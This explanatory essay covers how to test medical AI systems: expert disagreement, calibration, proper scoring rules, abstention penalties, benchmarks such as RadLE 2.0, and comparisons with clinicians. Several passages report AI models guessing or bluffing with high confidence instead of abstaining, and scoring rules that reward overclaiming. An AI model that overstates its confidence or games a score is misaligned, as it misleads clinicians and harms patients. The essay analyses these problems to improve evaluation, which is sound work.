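Splitting the results still leaves one official answer for each case, even when the vote was three to two. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, replace it with a range of answers that the experts' opinions make plausible. Their method has four steps:

1. Several experts judge each case.
2. A statistical model uses their judgements to estimate how strongly the evidence favours each possible answer. Since a few judgements leave this uncertain, it draws many estimates (1,000 in the study) instead of one.
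3. In each draw, the answer with the most support becomes the reference answer, and the tester scores the machine against it.
4. The machine's final score is the average over all the draws.

A simplified yes-or-no version shows what this does. Suppose three of five experts call a mole malignant. If every possible division of opinion among experts was equally likely before the vote, there is now about a 66% chance that most experts would call it malignant. A machine that answers "malignant" gets 0.66 of a point, and one that answers "benign" gets 0.34. After a vote of four to one, the majority answer earns 0.89, and after a unanimous vote it earns 0.98. On the invented set of 1,000 images, a machine that matched the panel's majority every time would score

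(700 × 0.98 + 200 × 0.89 + 100 × 0.66) / 1,000 ≈ 93%,

instead of the 100% it would get if the vote were simply the truth.

Stutz and colleagues applied the full method to photographs of skin conditions, for which dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses by likelihood. Each model chose three of 419 conditions. In one case, the most likely diagnoses were hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Model A chose hemangioma but not melanoma, while model B chose both. If the testers had treated hemangioma as the only correct answer, both models would have got full marks. Averaging over the plausible answers gave model A 70% and model B 100%, which seems fairer to a patient who might have melanoma.

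Across the whole dataset, the leading diagnosis was seriously uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. A model's accuracy could differ by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, which is enough to make a one-point improvement doubtful. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk did not remove the uncertainty, so even accuracy on high-risk patients has no single value when experts disagree about which patients are high-risk.

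The average depends on the statistical model. Under a second statistical model that Stutz and colleagues tried, model A scored 52% instead of 70% on the same photograph. The tester must also decide how far to trust the experts. With complete trust, the method uses a single reference answer again, and with less trust the scores usually fall. Since nobody knows the right level of trust, Stutz and colleagues show results for a range of levels. A hospital should do the same, or at least choose the level before it sees which machine benefits.

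Two dermatologists informally reviewed some of the most disputed cases and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. Another photograph or a biopsy would help such patients more than another opinion.

### Comparing disagreements directly

The discrepancy ratio, which Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, proposed, needs no official answer. It compares the machine's answers with those of individual experts and takes into account how much the experts disagree with each other. In a simplified form,

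ratio = average disagreement between machine and expert / average disagreement between two experts.

A ratio of 1 means the machine disagrees with an expert as often as another expert would. Below 1, it agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other. For yes-or-no questions, the published version needs only summary statistics of the experts' answers.

Lovchinsky and colleagues report that their models far exceeded average human performance on this measure in two medical imaging tasks, and beat the best experts in the data. A machine can achieve this just by giving the most common answer, so the result doesn't prove superhuman skill. Suppose 60% of experts would call an image abnormal. A machine that calls it abnormal disagrees with a randomly chosen expert 40% of the time, while two randomly chosen experts disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The machine's ratio is 0.40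 / 0.48, or about 0.83, whether or not the image is abnormal.

A low ratio is still worth something. If the majority is usually right, a machine that reliably gives its answer spares patients the luck of which doctor they happen to see. (Whether a machine agrees with experts closely enough to replace one of them calls for a separate test.)

### When the experts agree on the wrong answer

All these methods score the machine against expert opinion, so a machine that copies the experts' mistakes beats one that avoids them, as with the experts' estimates for cardiac arrest patients. Splitting the results by agreement doesn't help. If the five experts were unanimously wrong about 14 of the 700 clear images in the invented set, a perfect machine would score 98% on the clear images and a machine that copied the experts would score 100%. The perfect machine would be marked wrong on 14 images in the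 group where errors seem least excusable.

Experts sometimes agree on wrong answers. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), dermatologists examined magnified skin images that AI models had consistently misclassified. They identified no cases of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, among these images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the recorded diagnoses was 0.61 on a comparison set but only 0.08 on the difficult images. Their agreement with one another fell less, from 0.46 to 0.28. The two kinds of agreement were measured with slightly different statistics, but on the difficult images the dermatologists seem to have agreed with one another more than with the recorded diagnoses. Some of those diagnoses may have been wrong, which would produce the same pattern.

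Asking the experts again may not expose such errors. In the mammogram rereadings, radiologists were also more consistent when most of the group agreed on the wrong answer. An outside check, such as surgery or a laboratory test, is better evidence, though it can also be inconclusive. *The problem with the ‘truth’* (2026) notes that scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often conflict in cases of endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside the womb. It suggests recording the likelihood of disease instead of a yes or no.

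For some tasks, no outside check can settle whether the machine is right. Whether a comment is cruel depends at least partly on how people take it, so a machine can't be right about that if every reasonable reader disagrees. The choice of judges matters more than how their answers are counted. *Beyond Consensus* points out that combining the answers into one can erase minority views, which makes it a choice about values as well as a technical step. If most members of a panel have never been the target of an insult, adding more people like them will make the score more precise but won't correct for what they miss.

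Where an outside check exists, the hospital doesn't have to apply it to every patient. The hypothetical machine disagreed with the panel on only 15 of the 700 images on which the panel was unanimous, so doctors could follow up those 15 patients with a biopsy or a later scan. If the machine proves right about most of them, it is catching things experts miss. Doctors should also follow up a random sample of the other 685, because the machine and all five experts may have made the same mistake.

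## Testing whether the machine can tell when it is unsure

Few hospitals can follow up every scan with a biopsy or a second reader. If the machine reported its confidence in each answer, doctors could concentrate on the doubtful ones. This works only if the confidence is lower when the machine is more likely to be wrong, and some machines fail even easy tests of this.

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced mammograms with a blank image, no image, or an unrelated photograph, and let the models choose "none of the above". Only InternVL and Qwen chose it much more often after the swap, in 75–100% of cases when the task was to grade how suspicious the mammogram looked. Lingshu declined the unrelated photograph but not the blank or missing image. MedGemma never declined to give a grade. Any buyer can repeat this check cheaply, but passing it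 shows little about how a machine handles a real scan that is hard to read.

### Calibration and how to plot it

A machine is calibrated if its answers turn out right about as often as its stated confidence implies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a weather forecaster. At a minimum, her average forecast should match the share of days on which it rains. A much stricter version, which the statistician A. P. Dawid introduced in 1982, applies to every probability she uses. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance.

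To plot calibration, the tester groups the answers by stated confidence. Each group becomes a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated machine has all its points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one has points below it. Here is an invented machine with 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Overclaim |
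|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |

A doctor who relied on the 95% would expect one wrong answer in 20 and get one in five. Testers often summarise the plot with the expected calibration error, which is the average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction and weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.9 points. The plot is more informative, because it shows that the gap is largest where the machine's stated confidence is highest.

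Results from small groups of answers can be misleading. If 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, a sample of 20 will contain 16 or fewer right answers about 13% of the time. The tester should therefore print the number of answers beside each point.

A machine can also be calibrated on average but overconfident about one kind of patient. Suppose it reports 90% confidence in its answer for each of 1,000 photographs of skin. It is right about 95% of the 800 taken in clinics but only 70% of the 200 that patients took themselves. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its stated confidence, but that confidence is too high for someone who sends in a photograph from home. Plotting calibration separately for clinic and home photographs would reveal the problem.

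Good accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that higher accuracy did not go with better calibration among several leading language models, and that small models, with about four billion parameters, could be as well calibrated as the leading ones. Calibration may be easier for a small model. If it was trained on no Māori text, it can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model trained on some has to work out which questions it can answer.

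Training can make calibration worse. In OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model was well calibrated after learning to predict text but less so after the reinforcement learning that followed. A hospital should therefore repeat the plot whenever the supplier retrains the machine.

Overconfidence is often easy to correct. If the hypothetical machine's "95%" answers are right 80% of the time on a large and representative sample, the hospital can have the screen show 80% instead. The hospital would need a test that includes doctors to find out whether they respond sensibly to that number. But the correction doesn't help the machine distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

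### Scores that reward an honest probability

A tester who wants honest probabilities needs a proper scoring rule, which is a score that is best in expectation when the judge states its true probability. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference that Shen and colleagues reported for their cardiac arrest models. Glenn Brier published it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For one forecast it is

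(q − o)²,

where q is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better.

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time. If it claims 90%, its expected score is

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

If it claims 70%, the expected score is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

Honesty wins, and it would also beat a claim of 50%, which scores 0.25. To see why this always happens, write p for the true probability. The expected score then rearranges to

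p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The judge can't change p(1 − p), which reflects the uncertainty left in the case given what the judge knows. The judge controls only (q − p)², which is zero when the stated probability q equals the true probability p. A machine therefore gets a larger penalty for misstating its confidence, while the penalty for unavoidable uncertainty is the same for every judge with the same information.

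If the tester forgets to square the difference, the formula rewards false certainty. The judge with a 70% chance of being right then scores 0.42 on average for claiming 70% and 0.30 for claiming 100%, and lower scores are better.

Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is −ln(r), where r is the probability that the judge gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a judge is wrong, raising its claimed confidence from 90% to 99% increases its Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles its logarithmic score from 2.3 to 4.6. A wrong claim of 100% gets an infinite logarithmic score. This seems right for a machine whose "certain" answers nobody will check, but it means a single mistake can dominate the whole result.

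Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about today's weather. Suppose it rains on 300 days out of 1,000. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster gives 10% on 750 days, and it rains on 75 of them. She gives 90% on the other 250, and it rains on 225 of them. She is also perfectly calibrated, and her forecasts distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely.

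The Brier score separates these two forecasters, with 0.21 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Statisticians split it into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution.

Uncertainty is the score for always stating the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Miscalibration is zero for both forecasters. Resolution measures how far the share of wet days in each group differs from the base rate. The first forecaster's resolution is zero, so its score is 0.21. The second forecaster's resolution is 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.12, so its score is 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09. When a hospital chooses between two machines, resolution usually matters more than calibration, because the hospital can correct the stated confidence afterwards.

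Any faults in the reference answer carry over into these scores. If the reference answer is an expert's opinion, a machine can score well by copying the expert's mistakes.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people or machines give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Questions about the future are especially useful for testing language models, because the answers can't be in the training data. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), for example, tested how well language models could predict that year's football tournament.

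People also answered the questions in ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists ForecastBench's Brier scores from 2024, when the best people were clearly ahead of the AI forecasters. "Superforecasters" are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
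| Best language model, shown the crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Best language model, not shown it | 0.136 |

The gap of 0.04 between the superforecasters and the unaided model is larger than it looks. If the superforecasters had stated the true probabilities, the model's would typically have been off by √0.04, or 20 percentage points. This is only a rough guide, because nobody's probabilities are perfect. The model did better when it saw the crowd's forecast, but even then it only matched the general public. A tournament should report whether a machine saw people's forecasts, because otherwise the machine can get credit for copying them.

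The forecasting platform Metaculus reported a similar result for the first quarter of 2025 in "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" (May 2025), which *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites. Both results come from models that are now well out of date, so they show how AI forecasters did in 2024 and early 2025, but not whether the best people would still win in late 2026.

Even a current result would need to be based on many questions. *Foresight Arena* compares AI forecasters with prediction markets, where people bet on events, and puts any likely advantage over a busy market at only about 0.01 to 0.03. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions (an invented figure). Over the World Cup's 104 matches, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15 / √104 ≈ 0.015, so luck could easily produce a lead of 0.02. Over 900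 questions, the standard error falls to 0.005, and a lead of 0.02 would be convincing.

Paying only the winner can remove the Brier score's incentive to report honest probabilities. The score is proper only for an entrant who wants the best average score. If only first place is paid, an entrant who is slightly behind before the last question should claim near certainty, because an honest probability won't close the gap.

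### How accuracy tests reward guessing

A machine is sometimes most useful when it abstains, or declines to answer, usually so that the case goes to a person. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that language models learn not to abstain because of how they are usually tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher score.

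"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a language model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A test scored only on accuracy would still favour guessing, since a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and declining to answer earns nothing. Asking three times revealed the model's uncertainty because the dates differed, which a single answer could not have shown.

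The paper traces such errors to the way models first learn from text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to decline these questions, but developers want high scores on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues checked ten of those tests, and nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking guide may rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism.

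Under this marking, guessing raises a model's expected score as a matter of arithmetic. It is less certain that this explains why language models keep bluffing, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different marking schemes and compare them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* tested some of their ideas in training and reports that the results support several of them. Better marking would stop the tests from favouring the model that bluffs most, though it would not remove every bluff.

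### A penalty for each error

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the machine's chance of being right is c, answering has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. The machine therefore does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and declining otherwise.

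At t = 0.75, the penalty for each error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) On a 100-question test, a machine that gets 80 right and 20 wrong scores 80 − 20 × 3 = 20. A machine that gets 65 right and 5 wrong and declines to answer 30 scores 65 − 5 × 3 = 50. If the test counted only correct answers, the first machine would score 15 points higher.

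Which machine wins depends on the threshold:

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | 80 right, 20 wrong | 65 right, 5 wrong, 30 declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 20 |

The machines tie at 0.5 because the first one got 15 of the extra 30 questions right and 15 wrong. At 0.9, even a machine that declined every question would score 0 and beat the first one. A tester should therefore report how many questions each machine answered as well as its score.

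India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine already deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the threshold explicitly. If the machine isn't told the penalty for an error, it can't work out when to decline, and the test partly measures whether its developer guessed the penalty correctly. A tester can also run the same questions at several thresholds. As the threshold rises, a machine that can tell when it is unsure should decline more questions and make fewer errors on those it still answers.

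Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but consider this impractical for a general test because the harm varies with the use and the user. A hospital buying a machine for one job can set a penalty closer to the real harm. It also has to allow for the time a doctor spends on the cases the machine declines, and for the chance that the doctor may be wrong too.

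Suppose a wrong diagnosis does 9 units of harm and using the doctor's time counts as 1 unit. If the doctor is always right on the cases handed over, the machine should answer when (1 − c) × 9 is less than 1, where c is its confidence, so it should answer when c is above 89%. If the doctor is right on only 90% of those cases, the expected harm of handing one over is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9 units, and the threshold drops to 79%. Cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for doctors too, so a hospital that assumes its doctors are always right will have the machine decline too often.

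Unless the tester sets separate penalties, the scheme deducts the same number of points for every wrong answer, so mistaking melanoma for a harmless mole loses as many points as the reverse.

### How the error rate changes as the machine answers more cases

A hospital may want to see how much work a threshold would hand back to doctors before choosing one. It can start with the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate (the risk) against the share of cases the machine answers (the coverage). The tester sorts the cases by the machine's confidence, highest first, then works out what the error rate would be if the machine answered only the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on up to all of them.

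Suppose the two machines in the example are the same machine, answering everything in one test and declining its 30 least confident answers in the other. Add an invented result for its 40 most confident answers, and the curve has three points:

| Share of cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| 70% | 5 of 70 | 7.1% |
| 100% | 20 of 100 | 20% |

A department that will accept errors in 3% of the machine's answers could let it handle about 40% of similar cases, and one that will accept 7% could let it handle nearly 70%. If the machine's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the curve would be flat at about 20%, and declining cases would lower the error rate only by luck.

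The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, and a smaller area is better. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), which tests whether AI models can judge what is visible in a photograph, uses a reversed version in which a higher score is better. The score is 0 when the model's confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and negative when its more confident answers are more often wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate but differed sharply on this measure. A department that could hand its doubtful cases to a doctor should prefer the model with the higher score.

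The curve uses only the order of the confidences, so it can't detect overconfidence. A machine that gives 99% to its best answers and 98% to its worst can have an excellent curve even if both figures are far too high. If people will read the confidence figures, the tester also needs the calibration plot.

The order can also come from comparing models instead of from the machine's stated confidence. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, train several equally good models and look for cases where the models disagree. They imagine ten models that decide university admissions. All ten accept Alice, and would still accept her if her grades were slightly different. For Mike, five accept and five reject. All ten accept Mary, but she differs from Mike only in having a grade average 0.01 higher, so their agreement about her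 means little. Singh and colleagues therefore also test small variations of each case, and refer people like Mike and Mary to a human.

When the models declined the most ambiguous cases, the results were comparable to those of existing methods. A method like this is useful when a machine gives no confidence estimate or an unreliable one. But models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, just as experts can.

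### RadLE 2.0

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built RadLE ("Radiology's Last Exam"), a test that scores diagnosis and confidence together. The first version, in September 2025, measured accuracy on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best AI model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with a different setup.

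RadLE 2.0 (2026) compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

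The strongest models were close to the radiologists in accuracy, and Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model. But Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a person. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Models with publicly available weights and models built for medicine tried to answer almost everything and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

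Models that behave very differently can earn the same total. With 2,000 points over 200 cases, each case is worth 10. A model that answered every case with full confidence could reach 760 by getting 138 right and 62 wrong. Another could reach the same score by diagnosing 76 cases correctly and declining the other 124. The first would give 62 patients a confident misdiagnosis, while the second would leave most of the work to radiologists but misdiagnose no one. A hospital needs the counts of right, wrong and declined answers to tell which kind of model it is buying.

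The points also affect whether honesty pays. The Decoder doesn't list the points for each level of confidence, so suppose they rise in equal steps, with levels 1 to 4 winning or losing 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points. If s is the number of points at stake and c the chance of being right, the expected score is

s × c − s × (1 − c) = s × (2c − 1).

When c is above 50%, the expected score is positive and grows with s, so the best choice is always full confidence. A judge with a 60% chance of being right expects 2 points at level 4 and only 0.5 at level 1. Below 50%, the judge should decline to answer. Levels 1 to 3 are never the best choice, so the scale can't distinguish a judge who is 55% sure from one who is 99% sure if both want the highest score. The same thing happens with unequal steps between levels, as long as a wrong answer at each level loses as many points as a right one earns.

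If RadLE 2.0 uses such a scheme, it penalises a radiologist for reporting moderate confidence in a diagnosis that is 70% likely to be right. Her expected score at level 2 is 2 points, while a colleague who reports full confidence in the same diagnosis has an expected score of 4. Part of the gap between the radiologists and the models, in either direction, could then come from how readily each reported high confidence.

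To reward honesty about confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer has to grow faster than the reward for a right one as the claimed confidence rises. This table uses a version of the Brier score in which a confident right answer earns 10 points and a claim of 50% earns nothing. The last column shows the expected score for a judge with a 70% chance of being right.

| Claimed confidence | If right | If wrong | Expected score at a true 70% |
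|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +6.4 | −9.6 | +1.6 |
| 90% | +9.6 | −22.4 | 0 |
| 100% | +10 | −30 | −2 |

The judge now does best by claiming 70%. RadLE 2.0 could adopt points like these without changing its cases, but its totals would no longer be comparable with those already published. The first version deliberately used difficult cases, and if the second does too, its results are weak evidence of how well models read routine scans. The lab plans to keep adding models, so the leader may change.

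### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Tripathi's visibility test shows what happens when a rule has no penalty for errors at all. It asks yes-or-no questions about photographs, such as whether a room number is clearly visible. A right answer scores the model's stated confidence, a wrong answer scores 0 however confident it was, and abstaining scores 0.25. If the model is right with probability p and states q, its expected score is

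p × q.

The model should therefore always state 100%. At p = 0.7 it expects 0.49 for honesty and 0.70 for claiming certainty.

Overclaiming also makes abstention pointless. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses blindly and claims 100% confidence scores 0.5 on average, twice the 0.25 it gets for abstaining. The 0.25 is sensible for a model that reports its confidence honestly, because a guess at 50% confidence also averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rule works for models that already report their confidence honestly, but it doesn't encourage honest reporting.

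Tripathi chose to give no points for wrong answers because other rules can reward a model for giving wrong answers with low confidence. A proper scoring rule would also prevent this, since it never gives a model an incentive to choose an answer it rates as probably wrong. The separate ranking measure detects some of the overclaiming, because a model that reports 100% confidence in every answer can't rank its answers by confidence.

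Nothing suggests that the nine models Tripathi tested were exploiting the rule, but a rule can do damage even when no model is exploiting it. If a developer tries 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, this rule will favour whichever version claims the most.

### Choosing a score

| Use | Suitable score | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine must answer every case, and all errors are about equally bad | Accuracy | The score for always giving the most common answer |
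| People will act on the stated probability | Brier score | A calibration plot, and the score for always stating the base rate |
| Nobody will check the machine's most confident answers | Logarithmic score | The number of confident errors |
| The machine may decline, and the hospital knows how harmful an error is | Right answers minus t/(1 − t) per error | The number of cases declined |
| The hospital has not decided how many cases to hand to doctors | Risk–coverage curve | The error rate at the coverage it is considering |

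Whichever score it uses, the hospital should set the confidence cut-off on one set of cases and measure the error rate on another. If it tries dozens of cut-offs on the same 200 cases and keeps the best, part of that result will be luck, and the error rate will probably be higher on the next 200.

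## Comparing the machine with the people who do the task now

A hospital has to compare a machine's error rate with that of a person or group, called the comparator, to judge it. The comparator could be the best expert, an average expert, or whoever would decide the case without the machine.

### Choosing the comparator

Suppose a machine misses 12% of fractures on X-rays (all figures here are invented). The hospital's radiologists miss 10% on average and the best of them misses 7%, but the junior doctor who reads X-rays alone at night misses 18%. If the hospital would use the machine only at night, the right comparison is with the junior doctor, because the best radiologist isn't there then. The machine would cut misses from 18 to 12 in every 100 fractures. On the day shift, it would raise misses from 10 to 12.

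Sometimes the alternative to using the machine is waiting for a person. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) cites research that puts the average wait for a scan to be read outside working hours at about four hours. A machine that answers within minutes could be better for a patient with bleeding in the brain, even if it is slightly less accurate than the radiologist who would read the scan later.

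Comparing the machine only with the person who does the task now can also set too low a standard. If the junior doctor missed 40% of fractures, a machine that missed 35% would beat her, but the hospital might do better still by paying a radiologist to read the X-rays remotely. The comparison should include every option the hospital could realistically afford. The best expert matters when she is one of those options, or when a manufacturer claims that its machine outperforms every human.

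The choice also changed the conclusion of a real study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025). At a hospital in Singapore, 17 radiologists and an AI system read mammograms from the same 500 women, half of whom had cancer. The table gives the same kind of ranking score as for the cardiac arrest models, where higher is better. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI and the comparator were equally good.

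| Comparator | Comparator's score | AI's score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 consultants | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 4 senior trainees | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.013 |
| 9 junior trainees | 0.84 | 0.93 | below 0.001 |

The AI clearly beat the junior trainees, but its lead over the consultants could easily be luck. The paper calls that lead significant, but its own p-value is too high for that. Even the lead over the senior trainees is doubtful, because the researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 to allow for several comparisons.

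A team may do the task now. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so a machine that matches one radiologist may still be worse than the current service. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven studies of AI in breast screening. Three compared the AI with the joint verdict of several radiologists, and two with both a joint verdict and single radiologists. One compared it with older detection software, and one had no comparator. Because the comparators differ, an AI could "match radiologists" in one of these studies and fall short in another with the same performance.

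### Making the comparison fair

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, includes guidance on human baselines, which are people's scores on the test given to the machine. It asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the machine's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. A hospital can ask a supplier for the details the standard recommends.

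The machine and the people should judge the same cases, or cases that the testers split between them at random. The mix of cases should also resemble the mix in the real work. Half the women in the Singapore study had cancer, compared with about 1% in the screening studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed. Including extra cancers makes a small study more informative, but radiologists who see cancer in half their cases may become quicker to suspect it.

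As with the German mammograms, the people being compared with the machine shouldn't also supply the answers used to score both. Two of the studies in Zeng and colleagues' review counted only cancers that screening had already found, so the original screening team appeared to have missed none.

The machine and the people it is compared with should have the information they would have at work. If radiologists normally see the patient's notes and earlier scans, withholding them makes the machine look better than it is. Radiologists also need a realistic amount of time. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite reading times of about eight and a half minutes for a normal brain scan and 13–14 minutes for one that shows bleeding. Radiologists would do worse than they do at work if a test allowed only five minutes per scan, and might do better if it had no time limit.

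A fair comparison also needs enough people. Suppose four consultants miss 6%, 8%, 10% and 16% of cancers. Their average is 10%, with a standard error of about 2 points even if each has read enough scans for their own rate to be exact. Testing more consultants would reduce that error.

The people and the machine should each do the task without access to the other's answers. In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists didn't know the AI's results. If radiologists do know them, a study compares the machine with people who had its help.

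### The Moscow study of brain haemorrhage

Khoruzhaya and colleagues made the second kind of comparison. They examined 3,409 brain scans from 67 Moscow hospitals, 1,101 of which showed bleeding inside the skull. Three commercial AI services had analysed the scans, and the radiologists could see the AI's results before writing their reports. In the table, sensitivity is the share of haemorrhages found, and specificity is the share of scans without a haemorrhage that the reader correctly cleared.

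| | AI alone | Radiologists with access to the AI's results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 87.4% | 99.8% |
| Missed haemorrhages | 45 | 12 |
| False alarms | 293 | 4 |

This is good evidence against removing the radiologists, because radiologists with the AI did much better than the AI alone. It is weaker evidence about how radiologists would do without the AI. The AI may have flagged some of the haemorrhages they found, which could explain some or all of the 3-point gap in sensitivity. The gap in specificity is harder to attribute to the AI's help, since the radiologists rejected nearly all of its false alarms.

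The two experts who set the reference answers could see the AI's results and the radiologists' reports. If they tended to side with the radiologists on doubtful scans, the radiologists' figures are too high.

None of the 12 haemorrhages that the radiologists missed was among the 45 that the AI missed. The researchers concluded that AI could be useful as a second reader. But if the two sets of misses were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 45 × 12 / 1,101, or about half a case, so finding none is unsurprising. The radiologists also had access to the AI's results when they missed those 12 and were free to ignore them, so a second reader may help only if somebody has to resolve each disagreement.

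### Testing whether the machine is close enough

Even with a fair comparison, the hospital has to decide how much worse than people the machine may be. In a non-inferiority test, it sets this limit, called the margin, in advance. The machine passes only if the results make it implausible that it is worse by that much or more.

In an invented trial, people miss 10% of cancers, the machine misses 11%, and the margin is 3 points. The difference of 1 point is well inside the margin, but the machine may have been lucky. The tester therefore works out the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference. If m is the machine's miss rate, h is the human rate, and each reads a separate group of n cancer cases, the upper limit is

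(m − h) + 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n + h(1 − h)/n).

With 1,000 cancer cases in each group, the upper limit is 0.01 + 1.96 × 0.0137 ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points. The true shortfall could plausibly exceed 3 points, so the machine fails. With 3,000 in each group, the upper limit is about 2.6 points and the machine passes, although its miss rate is the same. The smaller trial had too few cases to show that the machine was acceptable, but it didn't prove that the machine was unacceptable either.

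A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish that a machine is as good as people, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does. The table shows why, using the same miss rates of 10% and 11%.

| Cancer cases per group | Machine's extra misses, 95% interval | Significant difference? | Passes with a 3-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7.5 to 9.5 points | No | No |
| 1,000 | −1.7 to 3.7 points | No | No |
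| 3,000 | −0.6 to 2.6 points | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.2 to 1.8 points | Yes | Yes |

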